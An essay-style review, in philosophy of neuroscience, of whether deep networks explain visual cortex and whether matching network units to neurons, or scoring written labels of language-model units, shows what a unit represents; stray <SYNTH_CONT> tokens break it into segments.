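Stimulation experiments gave strong evidence that the brain uses area MT's responses as information about motion, but nobody has comparable evidence for the features of a deep network. Defenders of predictive models can reply that a good enough model already explains how the visual system works, or that once we have such an explanation, we no longer need to say what a neuron represents.

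These replies concern different questions, and it helps to keep them apart. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues offer five guidelines for the debate about explanation. One is to specify what the model should explain, since a model of firing rates may explain little about colour vision or object recognition. Another is to specify which properties of the model the researcher attributes to the brain. For example, a model might detect edges by subtracting a broad blur of the image from a narrow one. Saying that cells in the relay between the eye and V1 do the same subtraction is a further claim, and saying that those cells represent edges is a stronger one.

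### When a network counts as a mechanism

The usual standard for a mechanistic explanation comes from the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver, who call it model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. A model meets it if its variables correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Deep networks seem to fail this standard because their units don't correspond to particular neurons, or their fitted readout weights to synapses.

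In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021; journal version 2024), the first of two papers, Cao and Yamins argue that some networks do meet the standard at the right level of detail. They add two conditions to the standard and call the result 3M++.

The first condition is that the model must perform the task on new inputs of the kind the animal receives. The right description is the least detailed one that does this and also predicts the animal's behaviour. A diagram with one box per visual area is too coarse, because it can't recognise anything in an image. The hypothetical observer described by Yamins and colleagues also fails, because it is given every category label instead of having to work them out from pixels.

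The second condition concerns the map from model to brain. No two monkeys have matching sets of IT neurons, so researchers who compare monkeys predict each neuron *i* in one animal from a weighted sum of the neurons *j* in another:

response of neuron *i* in monkey T = Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ × response of neuron *j* in monkey S

Cao and Yamins propose comparing a model with a monkey using the same kind of map that relates one monkey to another. On their view, if monkeys correspond to one another only through weighted sums, it is unfair to demand a closer correspondence from a network, and fitting a readout is no more suspect than comparing two animals.

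The conditions exclude some very accurate models. One team trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input and output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network predicted well on new data, but its layers don't correspond to parts of the cell, so Cao and Yamins don't count it as a mechanism. They consider recognition networks reasonably good, though imperfect, mechanistic models of the visual pathway, because successive layers predict responses in successive areas through the right kind of map.

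How good a network's predictions are depends partly on the ceiling they are compared with. Cao and Yamins put the correlation between the network and IT at about 0.7, and between one monkey's IT and another's at about 0.8, a figure from unpublished work. They conclude that the network explains about 87% of the variance that another monkey could explain. But 87% is the ratio of the correlations, and variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the figure should be about 77%. By their own standard, the mechanism is less complete than they suggest.

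The second condition also limits what we can learn about a single neuron from a successful model. If the correspondence holds only up to weighted sums, the network's features can be rewritten in another basis without worsening the match. Cao and Yamins suspect that the right maps are stricter. Weighted mixtures of Gabor filters need not be Gabor filters themselves, yet simple cells that resemble Gabor filters turn up reliably in V1.

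In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) look for the strictest class of maps that still accurately predicts one animal's neural responses from another's. They then apply that class in both directions between model and brain. Mapping from brain to model is a useful check because brain responses should predict a network poorly if it has many features the brain lacks. They conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting responses well and getting the mechanism right.

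### Hard tasks and few solutions

Networks trained only to name objects predict the responses of neurons, even though only the final readout is fitted to neural data. In their second paper, Cao and Yamins argue that this would be close to a miracle if the networks shared nothing important with the brain. They compare the case to the discovery of DNA's structure. Watson and Crick's model implied a particular pattern of spots in X-ray photographs that most other structures would not have produced, so finding that pattern was strong evidence for the model.

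The comparison is reasonable for IT, where training clearly improves prediction, but weaker for V1, where random networks predict almost as well as trained ones. Very different networks also predict about equally well, so their success is evidence only for what they have in common.

Cao and Yamins think that what models and brains have in common comes from the task. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The harder the task, the fewer the solutions, so two systems that solve a hard task are likely to resemble each other. They call this the contravariance principle. They admit that it may not apply to a given brain area, since accidents of evolution or limits on development could have fixed its structure instead.

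Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove versions of the principle for networks whose units apply a simple nonlinear function. Suppose two units in one network receive inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂, and each replaces negative values with zero. In a second network, the corresponding inputs are (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. Before the nonlinear step, weighted sums of either pair give the other. After it, the first network's outputs bend where *z*₁ or *z*₂ crosses zero, while the second network's outputs bend where *z*₁ = −*z*₂ or *z*₁ = *z*₂, so weighted sums of one network's outputs can no longer reproduce the other's.

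So if a linear map connects the two networks both at this layer and at the next, the units that the task relies on must match one to one, apart from their order and scale. If the task requires a layer to use at least *m* of its *d* units nonlinearly, at least *m*/*d* of the units must match. For example, if it requires 300 of 1,000 units, at least 30% must match. A second theorem covers networks without redundant units, which Yamins and Nayebi call minimal. In these networks, agreement at the final layer implies agreement at the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

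This partly answers the feature fallacy. An encoding model only takes a weighted sum of its features, so any basis for the same feature space fits equally well, but a network also passes them through a nonlinear step, which can single out one basis. But the theorems' conditions are demanding. Huang and colleagues changed trained networks' internal representations considerably while nearly preserving their outputs, which suggests that ordinary networks may be far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi say that whether real networks and brains are minimal still has to be tested. They also haven't calculated the constants that determine how much matching follows from an imperfect fit, so we can't yet say how many units in a real network should match neurons in IT.

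### Prediction, mechanism and understanding

A model can predict accurately without capturing what produces the data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a network trained on simulated orbits that could predict the planets' movements but did not learn the laws behind them. The essay compares this to the epicycles of ancient astronomy, which gave good predictions for a thousand years.

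Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, accepts that abstract models can describe mechanisms but denies that these networks do. Much of the evidence comes from representational similarity analysis, whose results depend on how the researcher measures the distance between activity patterns. Take three neurons and these two pairs of response patterns:

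| Pair of patterns | Correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) | 1 | 3.74 |
| (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) | −1 | 2.83 |

One pair of neural firing patterns can be as similar as possible by correlation and another pair as different as possible, even though the second pair is closer by Euclidean distance. Correlation suits a mechanism in which later processing responds to the relative firing of the neurons, while Euclidean distance suits one that responds to the absolute level. Grujičić argues that researchers have no principled way to decide which measure matters for object recognition, so a good match on one of them doesn't establish that the brain and the network share a mechanism.

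This is a good objection to conclusions drawn from similarity analysis alone. It is weaker against Cao and Yamins, who rely mostly on fitted weighted sums and want to use comparisons between animals to decide which maps to allow. Grujičić also argues that the networks are too idealised to count even as possible mechanisms. I find the guidelines more convincing on this point, because all models leave some things out and distort others. A network should be judged on whether it is accurate about the properties that researchers attribute to the brain.

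Chirimuuta's *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020) raises a different problem, a trade-off between how accurately models predict and how much understanding they provide. Brain Inspired's *BI 072 Mazviita Chirimuuta* (2020) describes the underlying account of understanding as "non-factive", meaning that a model can help us understand something without being strictly true. A simple but inaccurate model may therefore be more useful for understanding than a complex and accurate one.

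In models of V1, for example, a short formula generates every Gabor filter, and anyone who knows it can work out roughly what would happen if the model lost its vertical filters. The best network layer in Cadena and colleagues' comparison predicted V1 responses slightly better, but it needed thousands of fitted weights per neuron. Cao and Yamins acknowledge this drawback but offer another kind of understanding, of why V1 responds as it does. On their account, later areas need such responses to recognise objects.

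Thobani and colleagues' claim that there is no trade-off concerns accuracy about the mechanism, so it doesn't answer Chirimuuta. A complete and correct wiring diagram of the visual cortex could still be too complicated for anyone to understand.

### From a fitted model to a circuit

Researchers can also take an accurate network apart. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues (2019), in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience*, did this with a network fitted to the responses of ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the retina. They had fitted it to responses to natural scenes, but it also reproduced several effects known from experiments with artificial stimuli. In one, a regular series of flashes stops, and the cells fire at about the time the next flash was due.

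To find out how the network did this, the researchers divided its response among its internal units. They increased the stimulus gradually from a blank baseline and measured how much of the change in output passed through each unit, so that the contributions added up to the whole response. They then kept only the units that mattered, which left a much simpler circuit for each stimulus. Most of these circuits matched mechanisms that physiologists had already proposed. The circuit for the missing flash was new, and it gave the researchers a hypothesis to test in real retinas.

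Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, made the whole model smaller. They worked in macaque V4:

1. Over 45 sessions and about 75,000 images, they alternated between recording neurons and training a large model, which ended up with 60 million parameters.
2. For each neuron, they trained a small network to imitate the large model's predictions. The large model can supply a predicted response to any image, so the small network had far more examples to learn from than the recordings alone could provide.
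3. They removed the parts of the small network that made little difference to its predictions.

The compact models had about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the large one and predicted responses about as well. They shared similar filters in their early layers, but each then combined the filters' outputs in its own way, a step that Cowley and colleagues call consolidation. One model neuron detects small dots, and by examining its consolidation step, the researchers formed a hypothesis about the circuit that makes real V4 neurons selective for dots. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* also reports that models of V1 and IT can be compressed strongly, so the result isn't limited to V4. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* likewise aims to simplify accurate models of mouse V1.

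These results suggest that the trade-off between prediction and understanding is less severe than the size of the usual networks implies. The trade-off remains, because 12,000 parameters are still far more than anyone can work through in their head. Compression also doesn't show that the small network's circuit exists in the brain. Several small networks might make the same predictions in different ways, and we can find out which, if any, is right only by experimenting on the V4 circuit itself.

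### Does the explanation need a content?

If physiologists confirmed the hypothesis about the dot-selective cell, connection by connection, we would know why it fires when a dot appears. Researchers would probably also say that it encodes dots. In WBHM's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons*, Cowley says that V4 cells "encode colors and textures and curves and very complicated proto-objects". The philosophical question is whether saying that a cell encodes something adds anything to the account of the circuit.

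Neuroscientists generally use "representation" for a systematic relation between neural activity and features of the world. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, thinks this use is legitimate. He also thinks an encoding model can help identify the right feature, as long as the model includes it.

Poldrack also makes a more ambitious argument, based on machine learning. A grey-scale photograph of Poldrack's cat has about 1.5 million pixels, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power of 1.5 million possible images of that size. No system could memorise the right response to each, so to behave intelligently it has to exploit regularities in the world. Poldrack concludes that it must contain internal states whose causal, informational and structural relations reflect those regularities, and considers such states genuine representations, in both brains and artificial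 networks.

This is a good reason to expect any capable visual system to have some representations. But the argument is about the whole system, so it doesn't show whether this particular cell represents dots.

Cao and Yamins get a little closer to a claim about content. They say that claims about what brain areas represent are partly claims about function, and their account of hard tasks suggests that V4 responds as it does because object recognition requires it. On function-based theories of content, that is the right kind of evidence, but it is too general to show whether a single cell represents a dot, an eye or a distant berry.

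The philosopher Frances Egan argues that a computational explanation can be complete without saying what neural states represent. On her view, which Heemskerk (2025) sets out and replies to in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, the explanation has three parts: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and what its states normally vary with in the environment. She regards anything scientists say about representational content as a "gloss" that helps readers see why the work matters. For example, scientists interested in face recognition might say that a cell represents faces, even though "two dots above a curved line" fits its responses just as well.

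Egan counts content as part of the theory itself only if scientists distinguish the states partly by their content and a natural relation fixes that content, regardless of what scientists find convenient to say. She thinks neither condition is generally met. An edge-detecting mechanism would compute the same function in a different environment, even if its states were then about something other than edges.

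I think this is the best defence of predictive models. The compact model supplies the dot cell's function, the confirmed circuit supplies the structure, and recordings with natural images supply the normal correlations. If Egan is right, critics can't complain that the explanation leaves out what the cell represents. But the defence makes the claim about content unnecessary, so it doesn't support inferring from a good fit that the cell represents dots.

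Error is harder to explain on Egan's view. When someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, Egan can say that the visual system computes the same function as before and that its usual relation to the world no longer holds. This explains the movement, but to call it a mistake we also have to say what it was for, and the three parts of Egan's account don't obviously include that.

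The argument may also prove too much. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that mapping a model onto a mechanism constrains computational descriptions without making them independent of the observer. If that is correct, the mathematical function may depend on scientists' interests too, and Egan would need another reason to treat it differently from content.

Heemskerk accepts Egan's two requirements and argues that some research meets them. The main example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells in macaque cortex that respond to faces. They found that each cell's firing varies with a face's position along one direction in a space of facial shapes and appearances. Heemskerk argues that the content is essential to the explanation, because a change in what these cells represent would change either how well the animal recognises faces or how it does so. Heemskerk also counts the content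 as natural, because it depends on what the system can encode and decode and not on the names researchers give it.

This reply supports claims about content, but it requires more than an encoding model provides. Chang and Tsao themselves decoded the faces from weighted sums of the recorded responses, so fully meeting Heemskerk's condition would take evidence that the macaque's brain decodes them too. Heemskerk also allows that content may be only a gloss in studies that don't meet the requirements.

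Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, recommends asking what scientists achieve by talking about representation, instead of the usual philosophical question of what property a brain state has when it represents something. Richmond's answer is that such talk lets scientists use the structure of one subject as a model of another. One example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers describe one of its parts, a pin in a slot, as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This gives them a model of how the part moves, and they know what to check in the device to see whether the model is correct. They don't need a definition of representation to do this.

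"This cell represents dots" could be a proposal to model the cell's causes and effects in terms of dots. Accurate predictions and a confirmed circuit would then be good evidence for it, but equally good evidence for any other description that fitted the same causal structure. Choosing between "dot" and "small round patch of contrast" might therefore be only a matter of convenience. Researchers make a stronger claim if they mean that the cell stands for a dot and would be in error if it fired at something else. To support that claim, they have to find out what the rest of the animal's brain does with the cell's spikes.

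## What follows when a single network unit matches a single neuron?

An encoding model usually predicts a neuron's responses from thousands of units, so its success doesn't show that any one unit behaves like the neuron. Some researchers have looked for single units that respond to the same images in the same way as a single neuron. Such a match would rule out many of the alternative descriptions that a linear fit allows, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the unit and the neuron represent the same thing, such as that a unit matching a "face cell" represents faces.

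### Pairing units instead of mixing them

Suppose a layer has 100 units whose activations are uncorrelated and equally variable. One neuron's response is the sum of all 100 activations, and another's equals the activation of a single unit. A linear fit to the layer predicts both neurons perfectly. But each unit's correlation with the first neuron is only 1/√100 = 0.1, while the second neuron correlates perfectly with one unit.

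The usual fit also runs in only one direction, from model to neurons. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports that models predict neural responses much better than neural responses predict the models. Experimenters record only a small sample of neurons, which may explain part of the gap.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, developed a stricter measure that pairs units with neurons. It can also compare two networks or two brains:

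1. Show both systems the same images and record every unit's and neuron's responses.
2. Subtract each one's average response and put them all on the same scale, so that only the pattern across images counts.
3. Calculate the correlation *r*ᵢⱼ between each unit *i* and each neuron *j*.
4. If there are equal numbers of units and neurons, pair them off so that the average correlation is as high as possible.
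5. If the numbers differ, allow a unit to divide itself between several neurons, or the reverse. With *N* units and *M* neurons, each unit gives out shares that add up to 1/*N*, and each neuron receives shares that add up to 1/*M*. Choose the shares *P*ᵢⱼ that maximise the score:

score = Σᵢⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ

A simpler method would match each unit to its most similar partner, even if several units share that partner. Khosla and Williams show why this misleads with an example of two three-unit networks that have nothing in common and a six-unit network that contains a match for every unit in both. The simpler method gives each small network a perfect score of 1 with the large one, so a wide enough layer would seem to resemble everything. Soft matching gives 0.5, because half of the large network's units have no match in the small one.

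Two systems with a low score may still carry the same features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that networks may arrange the same features differently across their units, especially when they pack many features into a few units. A neuron's counterpart may also be a direction across many units. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* contrasts the axes it found in single V4 neurons with the "concept axes" of one family of networks, which exist only at the population level.

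### Do units and neurons have preferred axes?

Each unit is one axis of the space of activity patterns. Rotating the axes replaces every unit with a mixture of units but preserves the similarities between images. If single units were an arbitrary choice of axes, the units of two separately trained networks should match just as well after a random rotation as before it.

Khosla and Williams tested this with pairs of image classifiers that differed in starting weights, architecture or training images. They rotated one network's activations by *Q*^α, where *Q* is a random rotation and α rises from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). The matching score fell steadily as α rose, in both early and late layers. The units of separately trained networks are therefore more alike than random mixtures of those units would be, though not identical.

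Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to recordings from several brain systems. They report that preferred axes are consistent across individuals, across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input. This is good evidence against the view that any change of basis gives an equally natural description of a population. But the scores are averages, so a particular cell may have no counterpart.

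Preferred axes can arise without having any meaning. A network applies its nonlinear step to each unit separately, which is why Yamins and Nayebi could prove that units must match under certain conditions. They also discuss an observation suggesting that ordinary networks meet those conditions only partly. When two networks are trained from different starting weights, each network's activations are close to weighted mixtures of the other's just before each nonlinear step, but much less so just after it. If every unit had an exact counterpart, the nonlinear step would not make the two networks less similar.

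Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, note that networks develop units selective for particular categories without being given any information that those categories matter to people. They trained 180 networks to classify small photographs while pushing the units in one layer either towards or away from those of a reference network. Networks pushed towards the reference classified more accurately, and the gap was larger for deeper layers. The researchers take this as evidence that certain axes help networks with nonlinear steps. The networks may instead have learned useful features by imitating a good reference network, whichever axes those features lie along.

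Matching can also distinguish between models that linear fits can't. Khosla and Williams compared four networks with fMRI responses from four people who viewed 1,000 images. Linear fits hardly distinguished between the networks or between three visual pathways. Under soft matching, convolutional networks matched the object-recognition pathway better than transformers did, and all four networks matched this pathway better than the other two pathways. Each "neuron" in this comparison was a voxel, so the result is little evidence about single cells.

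### Latent units and face cells

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, made a direct comparison between units and cells. They used recordings from 159 neurons in AM, a face-selective patch of macaque IT, made while two monkeys viewed 2,100 photographs of faces. They trained a network called a β-VAE on mirror images of the same photographs, without using the neural data. The network compresses each photograph into at most 50 numbers, the activations of its "latent units", and then reconstructs the photograph from them. Its training objective is

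quality of reconstruction − β × penalty

The penalty encourages the latent units to vary independently. With a high enough β, each unit tends to control one way in which faces differ. Researchers call this disentangling.

To measure how closely neurons matched single units, Higgins and colleagues predicted each neuron from all the latent units with a lasso penalty. They converted the sizes of the fitted weights into shares that add up to 1, and scored the neuron as 1 − *H*, where *H* is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that equal shares give 1. With four units, the scores work out as follows:

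| Shares of the four units | *H* | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The β-VAE aligned with the neurons better than every other model tested, including a face-recognition network and a hand-built model of facial shape and appearance. It did about as well as similarly sized subsets of the neurons. Replacing the neurons with random mixtures of neurons sharply reduced alignment, so the result depends on the axes defined by individual neurons.

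They also used 12 neurons to predict 12 latent units, one neuron per unit, and had the network generate images of faces it had not been trained on. People preferred these images to those from an ordinary autoencoder, which needed 30 neurons.

The overall alignment score gives little weight to neurons that the model predicts poorly, so a high score doesn't mean that most neurons have a matching unit. In only about 10% of the neurons did a single latent unit explain more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the hand-built model. The β-VAE had the best matches but explained less of the neural response overall than the hand-built model did. *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing* similarly found that several models predicted neurons in area MT about equally well, but the hierarchical ones aligned better with single neurons.

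Higgins and colleagues describe one neuron as sensitive to gender and another as responding to smiles. These labels came from 300 people, who saw generated faces change as one latent unit varied and chose the best description from 17 options. Across 11 units, an average of 32.1% of them agreed on a label, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5%, and people often split between related labels such as eye size and eye distance.

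The labels describe what people see when a unit changes. The network uses the unit to redraw the face, which gives some support to the claim that the unit represents a dimension of facial appearance. The match shows only that the neuron responds to these photographs much as the unit does. A neuron matched to the "smile" unit might respond to the curve of the mouth or the width of the cheeks. The researchers also excluded photographs with strong expressions, so these data don't show how the neuron responds to a broad grin.

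### Face cells and other objects

Cells in the face patches are called "face cells" because they fire more for faces than for other objects. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) recorded from cells in and around macaque face patches while showing the monkeys hundreds of objects. The cells' graded responses to non-face objects predicted how strongly they preferred faces. Features from networks trained on objects in general explained this relationship, but colour and simple shape did not.

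Suppose a cell's firing rate is twice an image's position along some axis in a network's feature space. A chair at position 1 produces 2 spikes, an apple at 2 produces 4, and a clock at 3 produces 6. If faces lie at position 6, a researcher who has never shown the cell a face can predict 12 spikes. The cell responds most strongly to faces, but its responses to all four kinds of object depend only on their position along the axis. Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman observe that real face neurons also respond partly to clocks, fruits and single eyes, which suggests these neurons may be selective for visual features that usually accompany faces.

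Other results are harder to explain by the features of an isolated object. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face-selective cells in two macaques also responded to the part of a scene where a body implied a face should be, even when something else was there.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that a face cell may not follow one rule throughout its response. They described 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects by 60 features computed from AlexNet. For each cell, they estimated the direction in this feature space that raised its firing, once from faces alone and once from objects alone. For AlexNet's units, faces and objects gave similar directions. For 151 cells in one monkey's face patch, the two estimates were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.16 and −0.07 along the two main dimensions.

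Timing explains much of the difference. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the directions for faces and objects agreed. The direction for faces then changed within about 20 milliseconds, reversing along the main dimensions in 62% of the cells, while the direction for objects stayed the same. The later responses were better for telling many individual faces apart, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the cells switch from detecting a face to distinguishing between faces. The early phase fits the general code that Vinken and colleagues describe.

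A match based on total spike counts could miss a change in a neuron's tuning during its response. Suppose a cell fires 8 spikes early and 2 late for one face, and 2 early and 8 late for another. The total is 10 for both faces, even though the counts differ in each phase. A unit in an ordinary feedforward network has one activation per image, so no single unit can match both phases. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay says that strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell's response to a stimulus is fixed, should be abandoned.

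In this case, evidence other than resemblance to a network unit supports the label "face". Shi and colleagues found that pictures of headless animal bodies made the cells respond more strongly than some faces did, but didn't trigger the switch. They also cite evidence that stimulating face patches distorts the appearance of faces but not of other objects.

### Boundaries between fine and coarse patterns

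Sometimes researchers describe a feature in a network before anyone reports something similar in the brain. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes units in an image classifier that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse or smooth patterns on the other. This contrast often occurs where an object in focus meets a blurred background. The researchers traced the units' connections and found that later units combine the detectors' output with other cues to object boundaries.

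The mouse V1 cells that Ding and colleagues called bipartite look similar, with a coarse pattern in one part of the receptive field and a fine texture in the other. According to He and colleagues, research on the internal workings of networks often assumes that the same features and circuits appear in different models. A detector shared by mice and classifiers would extend that idea to brains. But Ding and colleagues found their pattern with a model fitted to mouse neurons, so the resemblance is between two descriptions of preferred images. A closer test would be to show both systems the same images and correlate the responses of particular units and cells.

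Even a close match would not settle what the mouse cell represents. The classifier's connections give some reason to think that later units use the matched unit's signal as evidence of a boundary. The match would be a reason to test whether the mouse's brain uses the cell's signal in the same way, but only recordings or interventions in the mouse could show that it does.

### When a label can pass from one to the other

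Suppose a neuron correlates with a unit at *a*, and the unit correlates with the presence of a face at *b*. The correlation between the neuron and faces could be as low as

*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

If *a* and *b* are both 0.8, the neuron's correlation with faces could be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. If both are 0.7, it could be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. A neuron can therefore match a unit fairly well and have no correlation with faces, even though the unit was labelled for that correlation.

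If a unit's responses matched a neuron's perfectly, the neuron would share all of the unit's correlations with features of the stimuli. At Baker and colleagues' Level 1, the two would then represent all the same things, including faces and any contours that accompany them, so the match gives no reason to prefer the label "face" over "contour".

On accounts of representation that require the system to use a response, a unit and a neuron can respond identically to every image and still represent different things. Suppose a classifier uses the unit to tell clocks from plates, while a monkey uses the neuron to recognise other monkeys. A response to a clock would then be correct in the classifier but a mistake in the monkey.

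Labels can also seem better supported than they are when the reasoning is circular. A researcher might call a unit a face detector because it resembles a face cell, and then cite the unit as evidence that the cell detects faces. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* fits one recording channel's responses with network features and then describes the channel as encoding animacy. The fit alone doesn't show that the person uses that channel's signal, or that the network uses the features that predict it, to tell living things from non-living ones.

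A match between a unit and a neuron is more useful when there is already good evidence of what one of the two represents. Stimulation experiments show that the brain uses activity in area MT as information about the direction of motion. If a unit in a video network closely matched an MT cell across many kinds of moving image, it would be reasonable to hypothesize that the unit also represents direction of motion. But the network might not use the unit's output, or might use it to detect flicker, so the hypothesis would also need evidence about how the rest of the network uses that output.

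## Does an explanation that predicts a unit's activations say what the unit represents?

Researchers usually label a network's units by looking at the inputs that activate them, without using brain recordings. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have too many units for people to label by hand, so researchers have other language models write the labels. The researchers then judge each label by how well it predicts the unit's activations, which makes the label an encoding model written in words.

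### Descriptions scored by their predictions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Every unit has a separate activation at each token. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 units of an older model, GPT-2 XL:

1. Show GPT-4 excerpts of text with the unit's activation at each token, and ask for a short description, such as "days of the week".
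2. Give GPT-4 the description and some excerpts without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token.
3. Correlate the predictions with the real activations. The correlation is the description's score.

Suppose a unit's activations on the words "We meet Tuesday evening" are 0, 0, 8 and 1. Given the description "days of the week", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0. These predictions correlate with the real values at 0.99.

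In a model of visual cortex, the prediction is *w* · φ(*x*). Here the description replaces both the features and the weights, and GPT-4 uses it to predict the unit's activations. Those activations don't vary between repeats, so a perfect description would score 1. But different descriptions can still make the same predictions. For example, "days of the week" and "capitalised words ending in 'day'" would score almost equally on ordinary text.

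Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's summary of the project reports more than 1,000 units with scores of at least 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that descriptions captured more than half the variance for 5,203 units, or 1.7%.

OpenAI also pointed out that the method describes what makes a unit fire but not what its firing does. A unit that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. Since a description only captures a correlation, even a high-scoring description could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

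### What ten excerpts can miss

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain that each score came from ten excerpts, five containing the unit's strongest activations and five chosen at random. To see what such a sample can hide, take a hypothetical unit that responds strongly to days of the week and weakly to prices. In 10,000 tokens of text, it behaves like this:

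| Kind of token | Number of tokens | Real activation | Prediction from "days of the week" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Price | 1,990 | 3 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |

For simplicity, this example treats each excerpt as a single token. The five strongest are all days of the week, and about one of the five random tokens is a price. The real activations are 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the predictions are five 10s and five 0s. The description scores 0.98.

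Over all 10,000 tokens, the correlation is 0.24, so the description explains about 6% of the variance. It misses 1,990 of the 2,000 tokens on which the unit fires.

A description can also be too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a unit that fires only on "2000" and is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.9999⁵, or about 0.05%. The description would nearly always get a perfect score, though it is wrong about one of the two years it covers.

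### One unit, several apparent meanings

The choice of dataset can mislead researchers even when they carefully read the examples that activate a unit most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied unit 221 of BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the sentences that activated the unit most suggested that it encoded something about song titles, or perhaps a particular sentence structure. The top sentences from other datasets suggested different patterns. The researchers called this an interpretability illusion and found that it was common in BERT.

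If a unit's activation is 10 for song titles and 8 for lists of ingredients, its strongest examples will all be song titles in a dataset with plenty of both, but lists of ingredients in a dataset of recipes. Each dataset would lead to a different simple description that scores well on that dataset. The problem resembles the one with faces and curvature in photographs, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend a similar precaution, testing every hypothesis on several datasets.

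Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. On average, the unit fired on only 64% of these sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens that made the unit fire, and the description covered only half of them. For example, a unit labelled "days of the week" did not fire on one occurrence of "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

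Among these 300 descriptions, the original score did not predict accuracy on the new tests (the correlation was −0.1). This is partly to be expected, because all 300 had high original scores. Some of the errors may come from vague wording. More than 30% of all the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

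They then tested whether the units affected the model's output as their descriptions implied. For example, the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain units encode the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Replacing the activations of units with high-scoring descriptions usually changed the answer no more often than replacing those of randomly chosen units, though units described as responding to numbers had somewhat more effect.

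Units whose activations closely tracked the relevant tokens had much larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked them best accounted for 80% of the total effect. Selectivity was therefore a useful clue to what the units did when the researchers measured it directly on the relevant text, but the written descriptions had lost much of that information. No single unit was enough to change the model's answer in the expected way.

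### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Perhaps the descriptions were poor because single units were the wrong thing to describe. Many units are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one unit in an image classifier responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed in small networks how this could come about. A network with more features to store than units can give each feature its own direction in the space of activations. This arrangement is called superposition. Here is how three features could share two units:

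| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Songs | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that feature's row, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. When only cars are present, this gives 1 for cars and 0 for cats and songs. When cats and cars appear together, each comes out at half strength, so the arrangement works best for features that rarely occur together. No single description fits unit 1, although the network stores each feature cleanly.

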